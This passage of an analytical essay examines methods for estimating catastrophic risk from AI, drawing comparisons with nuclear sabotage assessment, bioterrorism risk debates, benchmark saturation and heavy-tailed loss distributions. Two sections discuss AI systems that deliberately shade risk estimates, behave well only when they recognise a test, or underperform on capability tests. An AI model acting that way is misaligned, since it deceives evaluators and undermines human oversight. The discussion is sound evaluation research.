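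Nobody has measured these correlations for catastrophe estimates, but Lorenz and Fritz provide a hint. In the first round of their ransomware study, different personas running on the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points per task, while the same persona running on different models differed by 4.8. After the personas read the summary of one another's arguments, the difference between personas shrank to 0.5 points, but the difference between models shrank only to 4.4. Replacing the specialists with five identical "superforecaster" personas also changed the pilot estimates very little. Personas are therefore a poor substitute for people with different knowledge. Lorenz and Fritz advise analysts to judge uncertainty from the first-round answers and from disagreement between models, because a single panel's final answers are too close together. Using models from several companies should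 help, though they probably learned from much of the same text and may share its gaps.

### Asking AI about the risk from AI

Jackson and colleagues warn of circularity when AI systems estimate the risk from AI systems. Part of the danger is that if developers underestimate a new model because nobody has discovered what it can do, a similar model on the panel will probably underestimate it too.

A more capable model might also give misleading answers deliberately, for example if it recognized that its estimates would affect which AI systems people restrict. None of its answers would need to look strange. The ransomware example multiplies seven factors, so lowering each by 10% would cut the estimated harm by more than half. A human reviewer would probably miss this, judging by SaferAI's test of its own review process.

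Analysts could partly check whether a model's errors lean toward reassurance by including seed questions whose true answers reflect badly on AI. This would work only if the model could not tell the seed questions from the others. It could easily recognize questions about past events, so analysts would need ones whose answers nobody yet knows.

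## Does a frequency make sense when an adversary chooses the attack?

If defenders block one method of attack, they may well face more attacks by another, because attackers look for the easiest way to get what they want. Reinforcing one pipe in a reactor, by contrast, does not make the next pipe more likely to break.

Suppose criminals make 100 attempts a year to break into companies through a flaw in widely used software. If 10% succeed, there are 10 break-ins. The software's maker then fixes the flaw for most customers, and the success rate falls to 2%. An analyst who assumes that nothing else changes will predict 2 break-ins a year. But if the criminals can deceive employees instead, and this works 5% of the time, they will switch methods and break in 5 times a year. The fix therefore halves the number of break-ins, whereas the analyst predicted a drop of four fifths. Fixing the flaw for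 the remaining customers would then prevent no further break-ins, because the criminals have stopped using the flaw.

Not every attacker can switch methods. If half of the 100 attempts come from people who only know how to exploit software, those 50 succeed 2% of the time and the other 50, which use deception, succeed 5% of the time, giving 3.5 break-ins on average. Some attackers may also give up. If only 30 of the 100 attempts still take place, all by deception, there will be 1.5 break-ins on average, fewer than the analyst predicted.

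A frequency makes sense even when an adversary chooses the attack, if it means what Kaplan and Garrick define it to mean, an imaginary count over very many years. But the count depends on the defenses and on what the attackers know about them, so an analyst has to state both for the number to be meaningful.

### Sabotage at nuclear plants

Although nuclear regulators rely on PRA for accidents, they have mostly declined to estimate how often saboteurs will attack. The *Reactor Safety Study* left sabotage out. The NRC's 1986 safety goals also excluded it, because the commissioners saw no basis for measuring that risk.

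Instead, the NRC defines a "design basis threat", an attacker that every plant must be able to resist. This is a well-trained group whose members are willing to kill and to die. They may split into several teams, have help from an insider, and use explosives, vehicle bombs and cyberattacks. The group's exact size and weapons are secret. A mock attacking force tests each plant's guards at least once every three years.

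The structure of a fault tree still applies to sabotage, although its probabilities do not. Plant staff use fault trees to find target sets, which are combinations of equipment that an attacker would have to disable to damage the reactor core. In the invented reactor from the first section, an accident analyst would worry more about the power supply than about the two emergency pumps, which rarely fail together by chance. But a saboteur who can reach both pumps can disable both, so the guards have to protect the power supply and at least one pump.

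With a design basis threat, a regulator can decide what a plant must withstand without knowing how often anyone will attack. But the definition gives no information about attackers stronger than those it describes, and where the regulator sets the limit depends partly on who is responsible for stopping an attack. In 2007 the NRC left hijacked airliners out of the design basis threat because it considered protecting the airspace a job for the military and other federal agencies. A plant can meet the standard and still be exposed to attacks whose frequency nobody has estimated.

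### The dispute over bioterrorism

The US Department of Homeland Security tried to estimate attack probabilities in its first Bioterrorism Risk Assessment, completed in 2006, which ranked 28 disease agents by risk. The assessment used an event tree that began with how often terrorists would start an attack and ended with the possibility of repeated attacks. Dozens of experts supplied the probabilities, including those for the terrorists' choice of target and disease.

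In 2008 a committee of the National Research Council, part of the US National Academies, advised the department not to use the assessment. The committee found mathematical errors and needless complexity, but its more basic objection was that the event tree treated terrorists' decisions as random events, like storms. It wrote that for decisions this complex, the probability of an attacker's choice should be "an output of analysis, not an input".

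Five committee members restated the case in a commentary, *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008). They imagined applying the method before the attacks of September 11, 2001. Experts would have given a small probability to the World Trade Center as the target and another small probability to airliners as the weapon. Multiplying these probabilities by the number of deaths would have made the risk look insignificant.

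The example proves less than they suggest. If terrorists had 1,000 equally attractive combinations of target and weapon, an analyst would assign each a probability of 0.1%, and the probabilities would still add up to the right total. The method fails afterwards, when defenders protect the combinations ranked highest and the terrorists choose another.

The committee also wanted the department to drop the stages for attack frequency and repeated attacks, arguing that a first attack would change every assumption in the model. Such a change would affect the expected number of attacks but not the chance of at least one. If the rate is 0.1 attacks a year until the first attack, the chance of at least one in ten years is 63%. The expected number over those ten years is one if the first attack doesn't change the rate, but 0.63 if it leads to defenses that stop all further attacks.

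Barry Ezell and colleagues defended PRA in 2010, arguing that every probability depends on what the analyst knows, so judging the probability of a terrorist's choice is not fundamentally different from judging that of a natural hazard. They regarded expected harm as a useful first indicator of terrorism risk, but did not expect any single method to be enough.

Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, answered with small counterexamples. Suppose experts rank five possible attacks by likelihood, and the attacker learns the ranking. If the attacker avoids the top two because defenders will be ready, and the bottom two because they seem too hard, he will choose the third, so any ranking would be wrong. If he instead trusts the experts and picks whatever they rank first, even a random ranking would be right.

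The department could avoid both problems by keeping its ranking secret. But attackers can do their own research. In Brown and Cox's main example, an attacker must choose between two targets, such as port cities. An attack has a 30% chance of success at port A and a 60% chance at port B. A successful attack on an unprotected port kills 1 million people. The defender can protect one port heavily, which cuts its death toll to 100,000, or both lightly, which cuts the toll at either port to 200,000.

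An analyst who assumes that the attacker will act on these odds will predict an attack on B and protect only B. But suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether an attack on B would work. There is a 60% chance that it would, in which case the attacker chooses B and kills 100,000 people. Otherwise the attacker chooses A, which is unprotected, and has a 30% chance of killing 1 million. The expected toll is (0.6 × 100,000) + (0.4 × 0.3 × 1,000,000) = 180,000 deaths. The table extends the calculation to other cases.

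| What the attacker can find out in advance | Expected deaths if B has heavy protection | Expected deaths if both have light protection |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing useful | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether an attack on B would work | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether each attack would work (and prefers A if both would) | 342,000 | 144,000 |

A defender who does not know which row applies can choose the option with the best worst case, which here is light protection for both. Analysts call this robust optimization. If the attacker turns out to know nothing useful, this choice leads to 60,000 more expected deaths than the best option would.

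Brown and Cox add that the risk in their example is lowest when the attacker can research both attacks, because the attacker then abandons some attacks. The number of attacks is lowest in that case, but the number of deaths is not, because an attacker who knows what will work succeeds 72% of the time, compared with 60% for one who has to guess.

The dispute continued in letters. Ezell objected that intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know, and that toy examples do not show that other methods would work on real problems. Brown and Cox replied in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011) that analysts cannot consider knowledge they do not have, and that one counterexample is enough to disprove a general claim. They are right on both points, but a counterexample shows that PRA can mislead without showing how often it does.

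They also cite research by the psychologist Philip Tetlock to argue that experts predict the actions of foreign leaders and fighters slightly worse than chance. That claim is too strong, because superforecasters in later forecasting tournaments did much better than chance on political events. Gerald Brown also sat on the National Research Council's committee and helped design one of the alternatives it recommended, so the two critiques are not independent.

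### Models of the attacker's choice

The committee proposed several replacements. The simplest keeps the event tree but removes the probabilities at the points where the terrorist decides something. The computer instead selects whichever option would do the most expected damage. A more ambitious version, which the chapter *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment* describes, has three moves. The defender makes an investment d, such as buying one of two anthrax vaccines. The attacker sees this and chooses an attack a. The defender then responds with a measure m, such as distributing the vaccine, if it is in stock. The analyst looks for

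min over d, max over a, min over m of [damage(d, a) − mitigation(d, a, m)],

which is the smallest damage the defender can guarantee against an attacker who chooses the worst attack.

In the break-in example, such a model would predict the switch to deceiving employees without an expert's estimate of how likely it was. It also tends to overestimate damage, because an attacker who wants something other than maximum damage will do less. But the analyst has to know which attacks are possible, and the model does not produce a frequency, because it assumes that someone is attacking. For a crime as rare as bioterrorism, the frequency depends largely on how often anyone tries.

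Analysts can also estimate what would happen if someone attempted an attack, and treat how often anyone will try as a separate question. The conditional estimate still depends on the attacker's choices. Brown and Cox point out that a patient attacker who waits for a good opportunity will succeed more often than an impatient one. The estimate therefore needs a defined attacker, much like a design basis threat. SaferAI's ransomware scenario, for example, specifies a criminal group of a stated size and budget.

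Analysts can use a range for the number of attempts instead of a single value, and check whether the decision changes anywhere within it. In Righetti's bioterrorism model, each attack by someone capable of making a virus causes 500,000 deaths on average, or about $4 trillion of harm at the value he puts on a life. Suppose a safeguard costs $1 billion a year and would prevent half of all such attacks. It would be worth its cost if there were more than one attack every 2,000 years or so. Righetti's baseline is one every 125 years, so the safeguard would still be worth its cost even if he had overestimated the number of attempts by a factor of 15.

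Using a range for intent also shows which results do not depend on it. If everyone in the model were ten times less likely to attempt an attack, the annual probability of an epidemic would fall tenfold with or without AI, but AI would still multiply it by seven. That ratio would change if AI made people more willing to try.

### Attackers' choices in the AI studies

In SaferAI's formula, attackers' decisions directly determine the number of actors and the number of attempts. In the worm study, the corresponding factor is the willingness to release a worm. In Righetti's model, the corresponding factors are the radicalization rate and, less obviously, the attacker's choice of virus, which is part of the escalation estimate. The probability of completing a technical step depends less on what attackers want, but they still choose which steps to attempt.

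A case from early 2025 shows how quickly attackers can move outside a scenario's definition. According to Jackson and colleagues, a criminal with limited technical skills used an AI coding agent to steal data from 17 organizations in one month and demand up to $500,000 for it. Because this was extortion over stolen data, it would not count in a scenario where the attacker must also encrypt the victim's files. By comparison, the baseline figures for SaferAI's ransomware scenario imply about 13 successful attacks a year for a group of ten. But this criminal became known because the campaign was so large, so the case is a poor guide to the typical rate.

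Most of the AI studies hold defenses fixed, which can make their estimates too high or too low, depending on who reacts. In the invented ransomware example, each success causes $200,000 of harm. Suppose AI raises the success rate from 6% to 12%, each attempt costs the criminals $2,000, and each success earns them $50,000.

| Situation | Attacks | Success rate | Criminals' average profit per attempt | Annual harm |
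|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 200 | 6% | $1,000 | $2.4 million |
| With AI, nobody reacts | 200 | 12% | $4,000 | $4.8 million |
| Profits attract more attacks | 400 | 12% | $4,000 | $9.6 million |
| Companies then improve their defenses | 400 | 4% | $0 | $3.2 million |

A static model gives the second row. It underestimates the harm while criminals are responding to higher profits and overestimates it once companies have caught up. Which error is larger in a given year depends on whether criminals or companies react faster, and small companies are often slow. In the last row, the success rate is lower than before AI but the harm is higher, so someone who tracked only the success rate would wrongly conclude that AI had made companies safer.

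Success rates from past attacks have a similar weakness, because they depend on which attackers chose which method. In another of Brown and Cox's invented examples, 46% of type A attacks have succeeded and only 11% of type B, but only because elite attackers have mostly used A. Type B works better for both elite attackers, who succeed 50% of the time with A and 91% with B, and ordinary attackers, who succeed 5% of the time with A and 10% with B. If better defenses against A drove everyone to B, the overall success rate would rise from 29% to 49%. The example does not explain why the elite made 1,000 attempts with the worse method and only 11 with the better one. Even so, AI could plausibly change who uses which method, and the old success rates would then be misleading even if no step had become easier.

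Static models are also likely to overstate the benefit of one company's safeguards. If a company blocks criminals from using its AI model, some of them will use a competitor's or one they can download. For those criminals, the safeguards reduce the harm only to the extent that the substitute is less useful. Similarly, Righetti's model excludes diseases that do not spread from person to person, so it would count a terrorist who switched from planning an epidemic to planning an anthrax attack as a success for the safeguards.

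The workshop paper by Jackson and colleagues lists ways to include such reactions. Modelers can give each variable a separate value for each period, write a rule for how defenders respond, or use agent-based modeling, which simulates many individual attackers and defenders reacting to one another. These methods are feasible, but they add quantities that experts would have to guess. Modelers could instead keep the model static and replace it often, but workshop participants doubted that the field had the resources to do so.

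### When the AI system can recognize a test

Unlike a pump, which works the same way whether or not an inspector is watching, an AI system might distinguish a test from real use and behave differently. An analyst could then no longer treat its test results and the risk it poses as separate facts and combine them in the usual way. Participants at the same workshop listed this among their concerns about using test results in risk models.

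Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new AI system would do something dangerous in real use. Suppose also that a test exposes nine in ten dangerous systems and never raises a false alarm. The table shows the chance that a system is dangerous after passing each number of these tests, if the tests are otherwise independent.

| Tests passed | If no dangerous system recognizes tests | If half of them do and behave well in every test |
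|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 1.1% | 5.8% |
| 2 | 0.1% | 5.3% |
| 10 | less than one in a billion | 5.3% |

In the last column, tests of the same kind add almost nothing after the second. This is another form of the common-cause failure from the first section, because the system's ability to recognize tests defeats all of them at once. The analyst has no good way to estimate how many dangerous systems have this ability. If it were one in ten instead of half, the chance would level off at 1.1%, but a long run of passed tests would look the same in both cases.

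The bias can also be in the opposite direction, because a model that believes it is in a simulation may behave worse than it would in real use. This may have happened in Anthropic's reruns of its cybersecurity incidents. Making tests harder to distinguish from real use would reduce both biases, as would monitoring what systems do outside tests.

Developers could also borrow nuclear regulators' approach to sabotage. They would assume that the AI system is trying to get past its safeguards and estimate how likely it is to succeed. Skilled people or other AI systems would play its part, as mock attackers do at a nuclear plant. The estimate would not depend on the system having behaved well in earlier tests, but the stand-ins would have to be at least as capable as the system. If the system deliberately performed badly on tests of its abilities, developers would choose stand-ins that were too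 weak. They would therefore need stand-ins more capable than the system appears in tests, but they have no record of past failures from which to estimate how much more capable.

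## Does an estimate hold when AI changes faster than the panel can meet?

The NRC's panel on pipe breaks took five years to report. The delay did little harm, because pipes were much the same in 2008 as in 2003. AI developers release new models every few months, so a panel's estimate can be out of date before publication.

Statisticians call a process stationary if its rate stays the same over time. The first section's formula for turning a frequency into a probability assumes this. If the rate changes, the analyst replaces frequency × time with the expected number of events, which is the rate added up over the whole period:

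P = 1 − exp(−expected number of events).

At a constant 0.001 accidents a year, the expected number in five years is 0.005, and the chance of at least one accident is about 0.5%. If the rate starts at 0.001 and doubles smoothly every year, the expected number is 0.001 × (2⁵ − 1)/ln 2, or about 0.045, and the chance is about 4.4%. More than half of those expected accidents fall in the fifth year. The first four years would probably pass without an accident in either case (99.6% at the constant rate and 98% at the growing one), so the accident record would give almost no warning that the rate was growing.

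Rates can also fall. Halstead and Righetti use a list of 17 major computer worms, of which 13 appeared from 1999 to 2004 and only four from 2005 to 2023. They credit better security, such as the regular software fixes Microsoft began issuing in 2003 and a change to the default settings of Windows XP that raised the share of up-to-date users from 5% to 90%. An analyst who had assumed the early rate would continue would have predicted about ten times as many worms as appeared after 2004.

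Their own base rate depends on the same assumption. Two data-damaging worms have done at least $1 billion of damage since 2009, which gives about 13% a year if the rate was constant. But both worms used methods from the same leak and appeared within about two months of it. Counting the leak as one event in 17 years gives about 6% a year.

### Forecasts that events overtook

The worm panel also forecast when AI would enable moderately skilled hackers to develop elite exploits. In the first wave of the survey, in July and August 2025, the median expert answered 2032 and the median superforecaster 2030. The study's summary gives 2031 for experts and 2029 for superforecasters.

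In early 2026, AI models were good at finding software flaws but poor at writing exploits, the programs that take advantage of them. Claude Opus 4.6 produced working exploits for a set of flaws in the Firefox browser only twice in several hundred attempts. Claude Mythos, which Anthropic previewed in April, produced them 181 times.

Halstead and Righetti now call both forecasts "conservative", meaning too late. Writing in mid-2026, they did not think AI had reached their threshold. Anthropic had not publicly released a version of Mythos without strong safeguards, and none of the model's known exploits met every criterion for an elite one. The closest gave complete control of a computer without any action by the user, but only on FreeBSD, an operating system that few servers run. Expert teams with large computing budgets had produced these results, not moderately skilled hackers. Still, Halstead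 and Righetti could not rule out that a downloadable Mythos without safeguards would reach the threshold.

AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, found that the best downloadable model of June 2026 was 4 to 7 months behind the best closed ones at hacking. With the same lag, downloadable models would have matched Mythos between August and November 2026. Matching it on tests would not prove that they met the panel's condition, but the forecasts were that they would meet it years later.

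Some skeptics accused Anthropic of exaggerating. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) recounts their point that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did equally well on a range of hacking benchmarks. That result is a reason to doubt that Mythos was unique, but not that AI had improved.

Even estimates of the pace of change went out of date quickly. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* measures models by how long the hacking tasks they can complete would take a human expert. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months. Over two years, the first estimate implies an eightfold increase and the second a 34-fold increase. Mythos and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends.

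The biological panel made a similar error. The Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a written troubleshooting test. Most respondents expected this to happen after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done it by April 2025, within months of the survey. According to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialties, while o3 scored 43.8% on the test.

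Forecasters also sometimes overestimate AI. In the survey by Parry and colleagues, the median virologist predicted that 40% of the novices with AI in the laboratory trial would complete the core tasks, and the median superforecaster predicted 16%, but only 5% did. These panels expected high test scores too late and practical help too early, so an analyst cannot correct both errors by moving every forecast to an earlier date.

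### Estimates tied to a capability

The main remedy is to ask experts how large the risk would be if AI could do a certain thing, and to estimate separately when it will be able to. The chance of an attack in a given year is then

P(attack) = P(capability) × P(attack | capability) + P(no capability) × P(attack | no capability).

When AI improves, the analyst needs to update only the chance that attackers have the capability, and doesn't have to reconvene the panel. In the earlier worm illustration, the risk of an attack is 4% a year if attackers lack the capability and 11% if they have it. An analyst who thought there was a 5% chance that attackers would have it in 2027 would put that year's risk at about 4.4%. If news of Mythos raised that chance to 50%, the risk would rise to 7.5%.

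SaferAI designed its curves for this purpose. Murray and colleagues describe them as "static, forward-looking mappings" from capabilities to risks. Parry and colleagues similarly had forecasters estimate the risk for different results of future laboratory trials. Their median forecaster put the annual risk of a major human-caused outbreak at 0.3% if 5% of novices with AI succeeded, 0.7% if 25% did, and 1.3% if half did. When the results of a new trial come out, an analyst can look up the corresponding risk.

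The meaning of a condition depends on when it is met. Respondents who expected AI to match virologists after 2030 may have also imagined other technology from the 2030s when they put the risk at 1.5%. AI met the condition in 2025, when little else had changed, and a later panel's median was still 0.3%. Organizers should therefore specify what else respondents are to assume, such as which safeguards exist and what other tasks AI can do.

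Someone also has to measure whether AI has met the condition. The worm panel's condition was a particular result in a trial with moderately skilled hackers, and demonstrations by a developer's own experts are a poor substitute for that trial.

### Saturated benchmarks

A benchmark is saturated when the best systems solve nearly everything in it. Cybench, the set of hacking tasks in SaferAI's pilot and its later report, is now saturated. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 89% in late 2025 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 100% in February 2026, and Anthropic no longer considers the benchmark informative. SaferAI's report of December 2025 treated a system that solves every task as a future case, but one appeared about two months later.

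The experts' curves end at the hardest task, so they give the same risk for a system that barely solves it as for a far better one. If better AI helps attackers more, as most of the experts thought, the last point on the curve is a lower limit on the risk from those better systems. BountyBench, the other benchmark in the report, could measure more further improvement at the time, because the best published system had found only a small share of the flaws it includes.

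Analysts can switch to a harder benchmark, but they must then question the experts again, because the old answers refer to the old tasks. The new benchmark may also soon become too easy. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known flaws in real software, the best Claude score rose from 51% to 83% in about five months. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) quotes a warning from Stanford's AI Index that "evaluations intended to be challenging for years are saturated in months."

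AISI keeps its test usable by limiting how much text a model can process on each task. Without the limit, the best models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate how long a task must be before they start to fail. Even with the limit, Mythos solved all six of the longest tasks, which would take an expert 8 to 12 hours, on every attempt. The limit makes models easier to compare over time, but the resulting scores understate what models can do. They are a poor basis for estimating risk because criminals can set their own limits.

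A threshold can also stop being informative before the benchmark does. On a test of laboratory work with human pathogens, a score of 31% is better than the median expert's. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives scores from 48.3% to 61% for the models it compares. All of these models pass the "better than experts" threshold, so it no longer distinguishes between them, although they could all still score higher.

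### Real tasks and changing defenses

An indicator can leave AI plenty of room to improve and still be a poor guide to the real task. The Beam report notes that the virology test measures knowledge, not the ability to carry out a biological attack from start to finish. AI beat most virologists on the written test in April 2025, but in the laboratory trial, the best models of that summer gave novices no significant benefit.

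AI may also help with some steps much sooner than others. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) reports that in controlled trials, people with modest scientific backgrounds wrote significantly stronger plans for acquiring biological weapons when they had AI. An analyst would get the wrong answer by using these planning trials to estimate laboratory success, or the laboratory trial to estimate planning.

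AISI's simulated company networks have a similar limitation. Mythos completed both, but they were small and undefended, and the model started with access to the network. AISI is adding active defenses to its tests.

An estimate would become outdated if defenses changed, even if AI's abilities were measured perfectly. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) argues that AI also makes it cheaper for defenders to understand code, find flaws and write fixes. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) sets this benefit to zero in its model of cyber risk, and acknowledges that the result is the harm from AI-assisted attacks before subtracting any help AI gives defenders.

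A defense can also become less effective without changing. When attackers exploited flaws in Microsoft's Exchange mail servers in 2021, owners had installed the fix on 80% of servers after 10 days and on more than 92% after 23 days. Attackers have usually needed days or weeks to turn a newly published fix into an exploit. Halstead and Righetti report that Mythos produced exploits for 18 of 21 recent Windows flaws, the first within 31 minutes of the fix. Companies that install fixes at the same speed as before are now exposed for longer.

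The biological estimates have the same problem. The experts who expected safeguards to lower the risk to 0.4% assumed that suppliers of synthetic DNA would screen orders. The commission calls screening against lists of known pathogens "increasingly insufficient". If the commission is right, the 0.4% estimate needs revising even if no AI benchmark score changes.

### Updating a nuclear model and an AI model

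In nuclear engineering, a "living PRA" is a risk model that a plant's staff revise as they change equipment or procedures and collect new failure data. American rules require operators of reactors with the newer combined licenses to upgrade their PRA every four years. For earthquakes, a small team checks whether new evidence would significantly change the hazard estimate before anyone commissions another full study.

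These arrangements work because most changes affect only a few branches of the risk model, and because the plant's owner makes many of the changes and knows about them in advance. An AI risk modeler usually learns of a change when a developer announces it, and one new AI model can affect every step of an attack. At the doubling rate AISI estimated in February 2026, four years would be about ten doublings. The worm panel first answered in July 2025 and the published study covers events up to June 2026, a gap of more than two doublings.

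Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe did not agree on how often to update AI risk models. They generally agreed that modelers should update them when new evidence appears, not only on a fixed schedule. Possible triggers include the release of a much more capable model, a new kind of attack, new test results, and the failure of a core assumption. They also proposed recording the evidence and level of confidence behind each assumption. Modelers could then check the assumptions against incident reports and logs of how people use AI systems, if companies gave them access.

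Not every trigger requires a new panel. When a new benchmark score comes out, an analyst can read the risk off the existing curve. If attackers start exploiting flaws within hours, the experts need to reconsider only the affected steps. A saturated benchmark or an unfamiliar kind of attack is a better reason to reconvene the full panel.

When a panel reconvenes, some members may not return. The worm survey ran a second wave partly because Anthropic had reported the misuse of its models for cyberattacks. Thirteen superforecasters answered each time, but the number of experts fell from eight to four. A change in the group's median could therefore be due to the missing experts rather than to new information.

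Triggers also work only if someone notices them. AISI tested an early version of Mythos and later received a newer one that completed a simulated network no model had completed before. A rule triggered only by the release of a new model would have missed this improvement.

An expiry date is a useful backstop. If the risk doubles every *d* months and the analyst can tolerate an error of a factor of *k*, the estimate expires after *d* × log₂ *k* months. If the analyst can tolerate a factor of three, the estimate lasts 19 months when the risk doubles yearly and 8 months when it doubles every five months. Nobody knows the doubling time for risk, and AISI's figures are doubling times for task length, not risk. The date is a judgment, but even a rough one discourages people from quoting an old number as if it were current. Halstead and Righetti suggest that developers setting capability thresholds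 consider expected costs over only about 6 to 12 months.

### The vanishing baseline

To estimate how much AI adds to a risk, analysts need to know what would happen without it, and this becomes harder to observe as more attackers use AI. Suppose criminals make 200 attacks a year, which succeed 6% of the time without AI and 12% of the time with it. When a tenth of the attacks involve AI, the other 180 produce about 11 successes a year, enough to estimate the success rate without AI after a few years. When nine tenths involve AI, the other 20 produce about one success a year, too few to estimate that rate in the same time.

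The criminals who still work without AI may also be unusual. If they are mostly unskilled and succeed only 3% of the time, an analyst who compares them with criminals who use AI will conclude that AI makes attacks four times as likely to succeed, when it only doubles the chance.

Controlled trials avoid this selection because researchers decide who gets AI. But people who learned their skills with AI may do worse without it than people did before it existed. The measured benefit of AI could then grow from one trial to the next even if AI didn't improve.

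Another option is to fix the baseline at a date. Halstead and Righetti did this when they asked what would happen if AI stopped improving. SaferAI's baseline instead assumes attackers who make little or no use of AI. A fixed date keeps estimates from different years comparable, but the comparison becomes more hypothetical over time. In 2030, an analyst would have to guess how criminals with the AI of 2025 would do against the defenses of 2030. Moving the baseline forward with each new model avoids that guess, but many small increases can then add up unnoticed, as the Berkeley researchers warned.

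Changes in AI can also make a model's structure wrong. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* calculates the additional attacks due to AI as a fraction of the baseline number. It acknowledges that if AI systems carried out attacks autonomously at machine speed, the number of attacks might depend on AI's capabilities rather than the number of criminals. SaferAI's formula would have the same problem because it starts by counting actors.

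Analysts need a baseline without AI to estimate AI's share of the total frequency of attacks, but not to estimate the total itself. Without that baseline, they could still compare the total with a limit on deaths or damage, but not with a limit on the damage that AI adds, such as the $100 billion that some companies use.

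## What limits the worst case when physics does not?

The amount of radioactive material in a nuclear plant limits what an accident can release, but analysts of AI risk have no comparable limit to use. Their estimates of expected harm depend heavily on how they treat the most extreme outcomes, and they may decide this through the shape of the probability curve they choose, without discussing it with the expert panel.

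### Limits in nuclear risk assessment

A ceiling on radioactivity doesn't directly limit the harm. Estimates of the eventual death toll from the 1986 Chernobyl accident range from about 4,000 to tens of thousands, depending on which populations analysts count and how harmful they think small doses are. The ceiling can also be higher than the radioactivity in one reactor. Analysts mostly used to assess one reactor at a time, but three melted down at Fukushima in 2011. Many plants also keep used fuel in pools, which can hold more long-lived radioactive cesium than a reactor core.

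Earthquakes have a limit too, because a fault can release only so much energy in one rupture. Seismologists calculate the seismic moment by multiplying the stiffness of the rock, the area that breaks and the distance it slips. The magnitude is then

M = ⅔ × (log₁₀ moment − 9.1),

with the moment in newton-meters. A typical fault 100 km long and 15 km deep that slips 3 meters produces an earthquake of about magnitude 7.4. If the rupture continues through two neighboring segments of the same size and the slip doubles, the magnitude is 7.9 and the moment is six times as large. Specialists therefore argue about how many segments can break together.

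Experts have underestimated the worst case before. Official Japanese assessments put the largest earthquakes off the coast near Fukushima at about magnitude 8. The March 2011 earthquake was about magnitude 9, so it released roughly 32 times as much energy. In 2002 the owner of the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant raised its estimate of the highest tsunami from 3.1 to 5.7 meters, but the water in 2011 reached about 14 meters.

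Analysts can also make the opposite error and set no limit. In the 1990s, they estimated the earthquake hazard at Yucca Mountain, Nevada, the proposed site for American nuclear waste, using a distribution with no upper limit on shaking. Seismologists later concluded that the rock there could not transmit the strongest shaking in the results. A physical limit is therefore also an estimate that experts can get wrong, but they can test it against fault lengths and rock strength.

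### What could limit the harm from AI?

The most obvious limits are the world's population and wealth. Both are so far above the losses analysts expect that they rule out very little. The world's population is about 3,200 times the average death toll in Righetti's model of bioterrorism, and a year of world economic output is about 10,000 times the damage from the NotPetya worm. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for companies that evaluate AI systems, distinguishes everything an activity puts at risk from the loss it is likely to cause, and cautions against using the first to estimate the second.

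The speed at which a harm spreads limits the total damage only if someone stops it in time. Suppose an epidemic starts with 10 cases and the total doubles every five days. It reaches about 10,000 cases after 50 days and 10 million after 100, so each five-day delay in an effective response doubles the worst-case total. In 2003 the Slammer worm infected most of the vulnerable computers on the internet within about ten minutes. Nobody could respond that fast, so the main limit was the number of vulnerable machines, about 75,000.

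The number of actors limits how many attacks take place, but not how much harm each one does. That limit would mostly disappear if AI systems carried out attacks on their own.

A record of few incidents is little reassurance about the worst case. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a study of insurance for AI agents, finds signs that incidents are becoming rarer relative to use while the largest possible loss from one incident is growing. If incidents become ten times rarer but the average loss per incident grows a hundredfold, expected harm rises tenfold. The record may still look better for years before a large loss occurs.

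Past attacks may also be the wrong kind of evidence for estimating the worst case. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) models two types of attacker. Most want money and avoid destroying the infrastructure they profit from, while a few want to destroy it. Suppose 99 attacks in 100 cost $100 million each and the other costs $1 trillion. The average is then about $10 billion, but an analyst whose records include only the profit-seekers would estimate $100 million. More records of the same kind would not correct this error. The model's conclusion follows almost directly from its assumptions. The real record includes destructive attacks such as NotPetya, but too few to show how large the next one could be.

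### How a cutoff changes the average

To convert an event's frequency into expected harm, analysts need the distribution of losses if the event happens. *Dark Speculation* (2025), a paper on combining scenarios with statistics, calls the ability to specify this distribution an essential precondition.

Suppose the harm is lognormal (its logarithm follows a bell curve), with a median of 1, in any unit, and a 95th percentile of 100. The standard deviation of the logarithm is σ = ln(100)/1.645 ≈ 2.8, and the mean harm is exp(σ²/2), or about 50. The table shows the effect of discarding outcomes above a cutoff and rescaling the rest.

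| Cutoff | Chance of a larger outcome | Mean harm after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 20 | 6.6 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 150 | 19 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 35 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 51,000 | 46 |
| None | – | 50 |

A cutoff at 100 reduces the mean harm more than sevenfold, although it affects only one outcome in 20. If the analysts instead count every larger outcome as exactly 100, the mean is about 11. Experts who gave the median and the 95th percentile could agree with any row of the table, because nobody asked them about outcomes beyond 100. Without a cutoff, nearly a third of the mean comes from outcomes above 10,000, which occur once in 2,000 events, and no panel has evidence about outcomes that rare.

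The cutoff matters even more in a Pareto distribution, in which the chance of exceeding a given loss falls as a power of the loss. Suppose every epidemic in a model kills at least 10,000 people, and a toll 100 times as high is ten times less likely to be exceeded. The mean toll is infinite unless there is a cutoff, in which case it is the square root of the product of the minimum and the cutoff. That gives about 316,000 deaths for a cutoff of 10 million and 8.9 million for a cutoff at the world's population.

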